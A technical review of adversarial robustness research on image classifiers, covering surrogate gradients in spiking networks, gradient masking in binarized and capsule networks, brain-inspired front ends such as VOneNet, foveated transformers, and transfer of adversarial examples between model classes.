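### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses over several time steps. Its running total, the membrane potential, is

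V[t] = τU[t−1] + W S[t]

where S[t] stands for the incoming pulses, W for their weights, U[t−1] for what remained after the previous step and τ for the share that does not leak away. If V[t] exceeds the threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and its potential resets. Engineers like these networks because suitable chips can run them on very little energy.

In 2020, Sharmin and colleagues argued that deep spiking networks are inherently robust because of their discrete inputs and non-linear activations. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, describe an earlier study by Sharmin's group that made its adversarial examples on an ordinary network with the same weights. They add that such attacks are inefficient because an ordinary network only roughly approximates the behaviour of spiking neurons.

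A test by Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, shows how much the attack matters. They took one adversarially trained spiking network with 87.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, changing only how the attacker calculated the gradient.

| Slope used by the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
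|---|---|
| Always 1 (the straight-through estimator) | 85.78% |
| Triangle of width 0.25 | 81.28% |
| Slope of an ordinary ReLU neuron | 80.73% |
| Triangle of width 1, as in training | 38.79% |
| Best single choice, an exponential curve | 34.29% |
| All 19 choices, counting any success | 27.8% |

An evaluator who used the straight-through estimator would have found the network almost immune to attack. Schmolli and colleagues report that evaluators usually reuse the surrogate gradient from training, which here overestimates robust accuracy by 11 percentage points. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) had already reported that the choice of surrogate strongly affects attacks, although earlier work had found that it matters little for training.

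Undefended spiking networks do badly even without such an ensemble. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 71.42% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, a single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 5.92%, and 40 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.02%. A larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.32% to 0.00% after seven steps.

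Wang, Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to neurons whose potential lies close to the threshold. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs a neuron that is 0.01 below its threshold, the neuron switches 42% of the time. At a distance of 0.2, it switches about three times in 100,000. They penalized potentials near the threshold during training and added noise to the neurons. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 5.92% to 17.20%, but accuracy under 40-step PGD reached only 0.42%. The surrogate gradient peaks at the threshold, so moving potentials away from it also shrinks the gradient, and part of the single-step gain may come from a weaker attack.

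The same question applies to a more favourable result. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNet networks were about as robust as several specially defended models, whereas Spiking-ResNet, a similar spiking design, was not. The paper's explanation is that most of SEW-ResNet's input gradients are zero, which limits what an attack can do. The study also checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking, but a surrogate gradient of reasonable size can still point in a poor direction. Attacks with many different surrogates would be a better test.

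### Training rules that hide the gradient

The training method can mask gradients too. Ordinary backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights the network uses to compute its output. Feedback alignment, one of several "local" learning methods, replaces those weights with fixed random numbers on the way back. Neuroscientists find this method more plausible as a model of the brain, and it may be easier to implement on a chip.

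Locally trained networks seemed more robust because attackers also used the random feedback weights to compute their gradients. In the neuron above, using random feedback of (−0.3, −0.8) instead of the weights (2, −1) would make PGD lower both inputs. A step of 0.004 would then take the sum from 0.99 to 0.986, further from the threshold. Lin and Sengupta confirmed this effect by replacing the backward weights of a small network with random ones, one layer at a time. The attack weakened as they replaced more layers.

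Lin and Sengupta then proposed a hybrid attack. The attacker copies the trained weights into a network with the same structure, calculates the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation with a surrogate, and uses the resulting image against the original. Because the two networks compute the same outputs, an image that fools the copy also fools the original. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of hand gestures from a motion-sensitive camera, the hybrid attack did more damage than attacks through the random feedback. It also worked better on locally trained networks without spikes, so the apparent robustness came from the training rule, not the spiking neurons.

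Ordinary networks still lost more accuracy than spiking ones under the hybrid attack. Lin and Sengupta suggest that rounding activations to pulses absorbs some of the perturbation. But this comparison used a single-step attack, which is a weak basis for ranking two model classes.

### Spiking and ordinary networks under the same attack

Schmolli and colleagues made a stronger comparison. They adversarially trained an ordinary network at a budget of 2/255, removed 90% of its connections, and converted it into a spiking network, which they then trained further. For the white-box attack in this table, they used one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD and repeated it on the spiking network with every surrogate. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it runs the same way on both networks.

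| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Spiking network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| White-box, 2/255 | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| White-box, 4/255 | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| White-box, 8/255 | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 500 queries | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 1,000 queries | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 5,000 queries | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The spiking network was ahead only at the largest budget, and under Square Attack only after 5,000 queries. Its lead of two to four percentage points could come from the additional adversarial training. Square Attack's search was also far from finished at 5,000 queries, since the white-box attack left the ordinary network's accuracy 13 points lower. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ordinary network was clearly better. At 2/255, it kept 35.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.0% for the spiking network. Their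 clean accuracies were 54.4% and 53.7%, respectively.

### Object detectors that keep reporting objects

Spiking networks may also fail differently from ordinary networks. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. Attackers usually try to make the boxes disappear by lowering the detector's confidence. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, ran the same ten-step PGD attack on four spiking detectors and the ordinary detectors they derive from. At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary detector YOLOv3-tiny lost 99.6% of its detections. EMS-YOLO, a spiking detector, lost only 29.0%, but its mean average precision, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. It kept drawing boxes, but nearly all of them were wrong. A safety monitor that only counts detections would have missed most of this failure.

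The other three spiking detectors lost most of their detections, as the ordinary ones did, so spikes alone do not cause the difference. EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four that meets all three of Kang and Baek's conditions for running on low-energy chips: it sends only binary pulses, adds instead of multiplying, and avoids dense matrix products. One such model is too few to tell whether these properties are responsible.

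The attack may be part of the explanation. It tries to remove detections, and on EMS-YOLO it removed 75.4% at a budget of 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack at 8/255 was clearly far from optimal. An adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps removed 89.0%, which is much closer to the ordinary pattern. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative, partly because perturbations made on other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO. A strong effect would have been one sign of masking, but the gradients could be poor even without it. Whether or not they were, EMS-YOLO lost about nine-tenths of its accuracy, so it was no more robust than the others.

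### Binarized networks

A binarized network stores each weight as +1 or −1, using one bit instead of the usual 32. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) describes the standard form, in which each neuron also outputs only the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The training procedure keeps precise weights and rounds them to +1 or −1 whenever the network processes an image. It computes gradients with the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding as if it changed nothing.

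Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected binarized networks to be robust because of the linearity hypothesis, which holds that ordinary networks are fragile because they are too linear. A network full of abrupt steps should therefore be harder to fool. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with a maximum perturbation of 0.3, an ordinary network had 17% accuracy and a binarized one had 78%.

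A third network in the same test cast doubt on this result. It was also binarized, but Galloway, Taylor and Moussa multiplied the activations in its hidden layers by a small learned number. Its accuracy under attack was only 16%, although its steps were just as abrupt. They concluded that the unscaled network was masking its gradients. Binarization brought no real advantage when they trained an ordinary network and a scaled binarized one against PGD. Under the single-step attack, the ordinary network reached 85% accuracy and the binarized one 85.6%.

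Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found the same false robustness on CIFAR-10. These are the results for two convolutional architectures under PGD at 8/255, with 20 random starts:

| Network | ResNet-18, clean | Under PGD | VGG-16, clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.46% | 0.00% | 93.31% | 0.00% |
| Binary weights | 93.18% | 17.91% | 91.53% | 38.49% |
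| Binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 1.94% | 89.69% | 59.26% |

Two of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs were present. More PGD steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network lowered accuracy more than a direct attack did.

Gupta and Ajanthan write the gradient of the loss as

β (p − y) J

where p contains the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, J describes how the scores respond to each pixel, and β is a number by which the attacker multiplies all the scores. Normally, β is 1. If the correct class leads by 50 points, its probability rounds to exactly 1, p − y becomes zero and the attack stops. With β = 0.1, the lead shrinks to 5 points, and a single rival class gets a probability of 0.7%, which is enough for a useful gradient. Rescaling does not change the network's decisions.

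A very small β would also fail, because β multiplies the whole gradient and would shrink it. One of the two methods computes the average singular value of J, which measures how strongly the scores respond to the input, and sets β to its inverse. It lowers β further if the correct class still has a probability too close to 1. The other method picks the β at which the gradient changes most when the input changes slightly. With only this change, PGD succeeded on nearly every image for both kinds of binarized network.

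The networks with binary weights but ordinary activations also looked robust under plain PGD, even though they had no abrupt steps to block the gradient. So in these experiments, much of the masking came from the flat loss at the end of the network, and less came from the steps that had motivated the original hope.

### Capsule networks and routing by agreement

Capsule networks have no such steps, but they do have a long internal computation. Convolutional layers first produce a set of vectors uᵢ, the primary capsules. Each one makes a prediction, or vote, for the output vector of every class j by multiplying itself by a learned matrix: ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. The network then combines the votes in a process called routing by agreement:

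1. It adds up the votes for each class, with equal weights at first.
2. It shrinks each total to a length below 1, which gives the output vector vⱼ.
3. It increases the weight of votes that point in the same direction as vⱼ, and returns to the first step.

For example, suppose a capsule initially divides its weight equally between two classes. If the dot product of its vote with the output is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, its new weights are e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 73% and e⁰/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 27%. After a few rounds, the length of each output vector is the network's confidence in that class.

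Several groups, including Hinton and colleagues in 2018, reported that capsule networks resisted white-box attacks better than convolutional ones. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with pairs of networks whose clean accuracies differed by at most 0.25 percentage points. The table gives the average L2 change each attack needed, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network.

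| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, towards a chosen class | Boundary attack, using only labels | DeepFool, towards any wrong class | One change for many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40, 1.82 | 3.07, 3.26 | 1.07, 2.02 | 6.71, 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.24, 0.93 | 0.31, 0.55 | 2.61, 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67, 0.60 | 2.42, 1.88 | 0.41, 0.80 | 2.46, 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37, 0.23 | 1.38, 0.72 | 0.23, 0.16 | 2.45, 2.70 |

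DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary, made the capsule networks look about twice as robust on three datasets. But the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled them with smaller changes on those datasets, even though it had to reach a particular wrong class. DeepFool must therefore have missed smaller changes. The capsule networks seemed to resist universal perturbations better, but against changes tailored to each image, they were easier to fool on CIFAR-10 and showed no consistent advantage elsewhere.

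Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing obscured the gradients. They compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network built on the same convolutional layers, both with about 92% to 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD at a budget of 0.031 reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0% but the capsule network's only to 17.3%. Their vote attack bypasses routing. It averages the votes for each class, uses the length of the average as the confidence in that class, and changes the image to raise the loss computed from those confidences. The resulting images reduced the accuracy of the full capsule network, including routing, to 4.83%. On SVHN, the capsule network's accuracy was 34.82% under PGD and 8.11% under the vote attack.

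Capsule networks also offered a way to detect attacks. They can reconstruct the image from the winning output vector, and a poor reconstruction may indicate an adversarial example. On Fashion-MNIST, a version of the vote attack that also improved the reconstruction fooled the network on 95.6% of images, and on 86.1% of all images it also escaped detection.

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) studied rotated and distorted digits, overlapping digits, and how compactly the networks represent an image's content. Despite the title, they did not test adversarial perturbations, and they say that no solid conclusion about adversarial robustness was yet possible. Their results do raise doubts about routing, since removing it from a simplified capsule network improved accuracy on distorted digits from 90.07% to 93.55%.

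The capsule network's remaining 4.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is above the ResNet's 0%. Gu, Wu and Tresp decline to call this an advantage, because the capsule network has more parameters and a better attack might lower its accuracy further. After adversarial training, the capsule network had 43.65% accuracy under the vote attack, and the ResNet had 43.91% under PGD. The ResNet was also more accurate on clean images, at 79.45% compared with 75.0%.

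## Retested claims: front ends modelled on the visual system

People rarely notice the small changes that fool image networks, so some researchers have copied parts of the visual system, hoping to make networks as robust. Spiking networks imitate the pulses that neurons send. Other designs imitate whole stages of processing, such as the retina or the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to analyse what the eyes see.

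### How VOneNet works

The best-known of these designs is VOneNet. Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, had noticed that networks with a hidden layer more like monkey V1 were also harder to attack. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports the same link. The designers of VOneNet therefore replaced the first layers of ordinary convolutional networks with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock, which works in three steps:

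1. **Gabor filters.** Each filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it responds to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width. The filters' properties follow measurements of monkey neurons, and training does not change them.
2. **Simple and complex cells.** A simple cell, like a ReLU, keeps only positive filter responses. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, as √(a² + b²) up to a constant.
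3. **Noise.** The block adds random noise that grows with the response, as the variability of real neurons does.

Suppose the two filters of a complex cell respond with 3 and 4, so the cell's response is 5. If the stripes in the image move by a quarter of a cycle, the responses might become 4 and −3. The complex cell still gives 5, while a simple cell that uses the second filter drops from 4 to 0.

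The noise is large. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give its standard deviation for a response z as √(az + b)/a, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.07 by default. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.9 for a response of 1 and about 5.4 for a response of 10. An ordinary network then learns to classify images from these noisy responses.

The DiCarlo Lab reports that VOneNet, which it developed, beat the original networks by 18% and the best earlier methods by 3% on a benchmark that combines white-box attacks with natural corruptions such as blur. These figures therefore do not measure adversarial robustness alone.

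### From small budgets to standard ones

The attacks in the original tests were also weak. Su and Kempe put them at 1/16 of the standard strength, which is half a grey level or less. They tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in front of a small convolutional network. They also tested the wavelet scattering transform as a front end. It filters an image at several scales and orientations, takes absolute values, averages them over small areas and repeats the process. Its filters are defined mathematically, without data from monkeys. Su and Kempe used a 20-step PGD attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws of the noise at each step.

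| Front end | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | neuron-like | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 filters | none | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Random filters | neuron-like | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, size 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, size 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets | none | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarially trained | none | 58.1% | 31.5% |

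The VOneBlock's 9.5% is slightly below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. Wavelets with the smaller amount of noise did about twice as well, with similar clean accuracy. Adversarial training did even better, although AutoAttack lowered its figure to 26.2%.

AutoAttack left the noisy models with higher accuracy than PGD did, at 27.6% for the VOneBlock and 39.9% for wavelets with the larger noise. The PGD figures are therefore the tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy. Su and Kempe used the version of AutoAttack meant for random models, so it should have been the harder test. Its weaker results suggest that neither attack handled the noise very well, and a better one might reduce the wavelet model's accuracy below 24.8%.

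Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, tested four designs with AutoAttack's version of PGD and found the same dependence on the budget. The designs were a front end that samples images as the retina does, a network with feedback connections, a network trained to respond more like mouse V1, and VOneNet. At small budgets, all four were about as robust as adversarially trained networks, or sometimes more robust, and lost less clean accuracy. At 4/255 and 8/255, they were less robust than the adversarially trained networks.

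### Biology, filtering or noise

In a follow-up study, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) explain why VOneNet resists only small changes to an image. Noise in the front end makes it respond differently each time it processes the same image. If an attack shifts the responses by less than this variation, the later layers receive responses much like those the original image could have produced.

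Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every unit and an attack moves the responses by an L2 distance of σ/2. An ideal observer could then tell attacked from clean responses only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising the attacker's budget from 1/1020, one of the budgets in the study, to 8/255 makes it 32 times as large. In a roughly linear front end, the shift grows to 16σ, and the observer is almost never wrong. Dapello and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell attacked from clean responses and found that this did become easier as attacks grew stronger. More noise can hide larger attacks, but it also makes images of different classes harder to tell apart, so accuracy on clean images falls.

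This mechanism does not depend on the details of real neurons. When Dapello and colleagues replaced the neuron-like noise with Gaussian noise of the same size for every unit, VOneNet was only marginally less robust. Noise also helped outside vision: adding it to a model of the inner ear made networks that recognise spoken words more robust, and a medium amount worked best. Networks trained with noise kept part of the gain even when the researchers switched the noise off for the attack and the test, so randomness that confuses the attacker cannot explain the whole effect.

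Su and Kempe, by contrast, concluded that VOneNet's neuron-like noise is essential, because the V1 filters had almost no robustness with Gaussian noise in their tests. But their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, while their formula for neuron-like noise gives at least about 0.76, even for a response of zero. Dapello and colleagues had matched their Gaussian noise to the average response. The amount of noise, rather than its resemblance to neural noise, could explain the disagreement.

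In Su and Kempe's test, neuron-like noise was not enough for adversarial robustness when the filters were random. However, the noise lowered the random-filter model's clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the model with V1 filters. The random filters may have produced stronger responses, which would make the same noise less effective.

Filters alone add little robustness. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that Gabor filters raised a small network's accuracy on attacked MNIST digits from 4.39% to 7.94% at a perturbation budget of 0.2. Both accuracies are below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

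A filter can also improve robustness without resembling V1. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One had a VOneBlock, and the other only smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution, as is standard in signal processing. Both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, by about the same amount. The study also generated artificial images that produced nearly the same internal responses as natural ones. People recognised the images made for the smoothed network much more often than those made for the VOneBlock network, so the model with the V1 front end was not the more human-like of the two.

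### Closer copies of early vision

Later work copied the visual system more closely but tested models on corrupted images, not adversarial attacks. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared two versions of VOneNet without noise. In one, the mix of filter sizes and stripe widths matched measurements from monkeys. In the other, the filters were spread evenly over the same ranges. On small photographs with blur, noise, weather effects and digital faults, the evenly spread version was 8.7% less accurate in relative terms, so the match to V1 mattered on this test.

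*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds the stages before V1. Its front end adjusts for local brightness, compares the centre of each small area with its surroundings, as cells in the retina do, and evens out contrast in one of its channels. On the same kinds of corruption, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 12% in relative terms. Adding V1 filters raised the gain to about 18%. The evaluation again included no adversarial attacks. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* extends this design by fitting the early stages to recorded neural responses.

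Neither study can show whether a closer copy of early vision resists attacks, because that ability is different from handling corrupted images, as the comparison with transformers showed. In the tests by Machiraju and colleagues, the network with feedback averaged 77.9% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 76.9% and 73.4% for two adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. The order reversed under strong attacks. VOneNet's advantage over an ordinary network on corrupted ImageNet photographs was only 0.1 percentage points.

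### Foveation and several resolutions

The fovea, at the centre of the retina, captures fine detail, while the rest of the eye's view is blurred. The eyes make up for this by jumping from point to point. A model can imitate this by processing an image at several resolutions or from several fixation points, so an attacker has to find one change that works in all of them.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took this approach furthest in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. Their network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last one, and combines the predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any single one. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The attacks also produced changes that looked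 to people like the target class, which seemed to support the result.

Jie Zhang and colleagues retested the defence later that year and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Adaptive attacks lowered accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An attack that produces changes that make sense to a person has therefore not necessarily found the smallest changes that fool the model.

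Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) build similar ideas into a transformer in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. The model gathers information at three scales for each image patch. In every layer, it then either processes each patch or passes it through unchanged. During training, the designers set a target for the share of patches to process.

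They report a 27% improvement in adversarial robustness over the transformer DeiT-S on 100 ImageNet classes. This is a relative gain in average accuracy, from 26.3% to 33.3%, over twelve attacks and one test with random noise. But an attacker would use the best attack, not the average one. The most damaging attack at 8/255 was a version of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step to the next:

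| Model | Clean accuracy | Under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| Foveated, all patches | 84.5% | 2.5% |
| Foveated, target of 50% | 81.9% | 3.1% |
| Foveated, target of 20% | 75.4% | 16.6% |

The three scales improve clean accuracy but add little robustness. Most of the gain in robustness appears when the model skips many patches, and part of it may not be real. The choice of patches is yes-or-no, so, as with a split in a decision tree, an attacker cannot use the gradient to change it. Akkaya and colleagues replaced the choice with a smooth approximation during training, but not in their attacks. An attack that used the approximation, or a black-box search with enough queries, would be a better test.

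Even a confirmed gain would be weak evidence about how eyes work, because the model differs from them in two ways that Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge. It processes every location at the same three scales, so the image doesn't get blurrier away from a fixation point, and it selects all its fixation points at once.

### Whether biological vision is robust

If human vision is accurate and robust, that counts against explanations that attribute adversarial vulnerability entirely to the images. The comparison is loose, because people learn from years of moving scenes rather than a fixed set of labelled photographs. It is also uncertain how robust people are, because no one can compute the gradient of a brain. Researchers have to design attacks on a substitute model, and an attack's failure to fool people is only weak evidence that they are robust.

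Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made adversarial images that fooled many networks at once. They showed these images to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. The changes to the images influenced people's answers, though the changes were large, at up to 32/255. Machiraju and colleagues interpret the role of time in this study as a sign that feedback in the brain, which needs longer to act, protects people. That is possible, but more time helps with any difficult image. The experiment does show that some adversarial changes affect both networks and people.

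In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) used networks fitted to recordings from monkeys to design small adversarial changes to images, then measured how the monkeys' neurons responded. The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained networks. They could be more sensitive than measured, because the changes were designed using the fitted networks rather than the neurons themselves. But a monkey may still recognise the object when one neuron changes its response, since recognition depends on many neurons together. The result weakens the case for copying neurons to gain robustness, but it does not show that monkeys misclassify the images.

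In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 images, to predict the responses of areas specialised for faces, bodies and scenes. The models predicted these responses about equally well, but changes to an image too small for people to notice greatly altered the predictions of most models based on ordinary networks. The predictions of models based on adversarially trained networks were much more stable.

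The researchers needed larger image changes to shift the stable models' predictions by as much, and these changes made sense to a person. Raising the predicted response of the face area, for example, made an image look more like a face. McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that adversarially trained networks are better models of the brain. But they did not show the altered images to anyone in a scanner, so the brain's response to these changes is still unknown.

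## Transfer of attacks between model classes

In transfer experiments, researchers make adversarial examples against a source model and test them on a target model, to look for weaknesses that different model classes share. Researchers have tested people and monkeys in the same way, by showing them images designed against neural networks.

### Measuring transfer

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) distinguishes transfer within a class, such as between two decision trees trained on different images, from transfer between classes, such as from a neural network to a decision tree. The usual measure is the fooling rate, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines as the proportion of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model.

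The transfer rate can be misleading without controls. Suppose that 900 examples fool the source and 390 of them also fool the target, a rate of 43%. If the target already misclassified 50 of the 900 original images, the attack caused only 340 errors on the other 850, or 40%. Now suppose that random noise of the same size makes the target misclassify 255 of those 850 images, or 30%. Only ten percentage points then depend on the direction of the attack's changes. One source can also look better than another only because its attack made larger changes.

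*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, which excludes errors the models would have made anyway. Fewer studies include a noise baseline. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that adversarial patches designed against convolutional object detectors also fooled transformer classifiers, but it leaves the comparison with random patches to future work, so any busy patch might have had some of the same effect.

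### Five kinds of classifier on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Transfer within a class was strongest for logistic regression, at over 94% for every pair of models, and was at least 49% between neural networks.

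They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training digits and measured transfer between model classes. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made against logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source. The 38.27% may not be a case of transfer between classes, because the table of results also includes attacks on each model itself. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made against logistic regression.

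The attack on logistic regression and the network could make large changes, shifting every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues matched the average L1 size of the changes across most sources, at 11.5%, but could not adjust their attack on trees, which made changes averaging only 1.05%. Examples made against the tree would therefore have transferred less even if the tree shared all its weaknesses with the other models. The study also had no noise baseline, and its percentages seem to include digits that the target misclassified without an attack.

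Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what kind of model they used. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples against that substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. This is a serious practical threat, but it is weaker evidence of a common cause, because each substitute had learned to imitate its target and two models trained separately might have less in common.

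### Many directions, some of them shared

An image usually has more than one adversarial direction. Suppose that moving along the gradient reaches the decision boundary after an L2 distance of 1, and that the perturbation budget is 5. If the model is roughly linear nearby, any direction works if at least a fifth of its length lies along the gradient. For mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so at most 25 such directions can work. Halving the budget lowers the limit to 6.

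Tramèr and colleagues used this calculation to construct perpendicular attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 5. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 directions per digit, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a convolutional network, they found an average of 15 directions, of which only about 2 transferred to another convolutional network.

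The number of shared directions depends heavily on the perturbation budget, so the figure of 25 is not a fixed property of the data or the networks. That figure is for a budget of 5, which is nearly four times the average distance to an error that Gilmer and colleagues measured for a convolutional network on MNIST.

Transfer also depends on how close the two models' decision boundaries are. Tramèr and colleagues measured distances along the adversarial direction and found that one fully connected network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened this gap to 0.63, still well within the perturbation budget of 5. The boundaries of logistic regression and neural networks were also close together, even in random directions. The gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when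 the SVM was the source, probably because of how that SVM combined its ten two-class decisions.

### An attack that uses no model

Tramèr and colleagues also made an attack from the data alone. To separate 3s from 7s, they calculated the average image of each class. They then shifted every digit by an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's, which is the weight direction of the nearest-centroid classifier. The altered digits sometimes contained a faint trace of the other digit, but a person could still read them.

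| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

This attack was not designed for any of the four models, so its success must come from something they all learned from the data. Tramèr and colleagues proved that it works on every accurate linear or quadratic classifier for this task whose weights align closely enough with the difference between the class averages. In their tests, models without this alignment were inaccurate. The proof does not cover the convolutional network, which was the hardest of the four to fool.

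Transfer fails on a task built from images of 3s and 7s. Two centre pixels in each image are set to positive or negative values, with opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Each pixel on its own is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes, so a linear model learns nothing from it. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly.

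Before this change, over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Afterwards, both models were still vulnerable, but to different attacks. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model, although combining them could fool both. Two accurate but vulnerable models can therefore learn from the same images without sharing a weakness. The task is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has this property.

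### Transfer that works better in one direction

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that some transfer between linear classifiers is unavoidable. Suppose that several linear classifiers all classify the same training set correctly. The SVM with the widest margin has weights w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the αᵢ are not negative, the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier in the group, with weights w and constant b,

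w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)

No term in this sum is negative, because the classifier gets every training example right, and at least one term is positive. Moving an input against w* therefore lowers the score of every classifier in the group, and a large enough move changes the predicted label. A similar result holds for most training examples when two classifiers learn from separate samples of the same population. The theorems guarantee a shared direction, but they don't guarantee that a small move along it will change the label.

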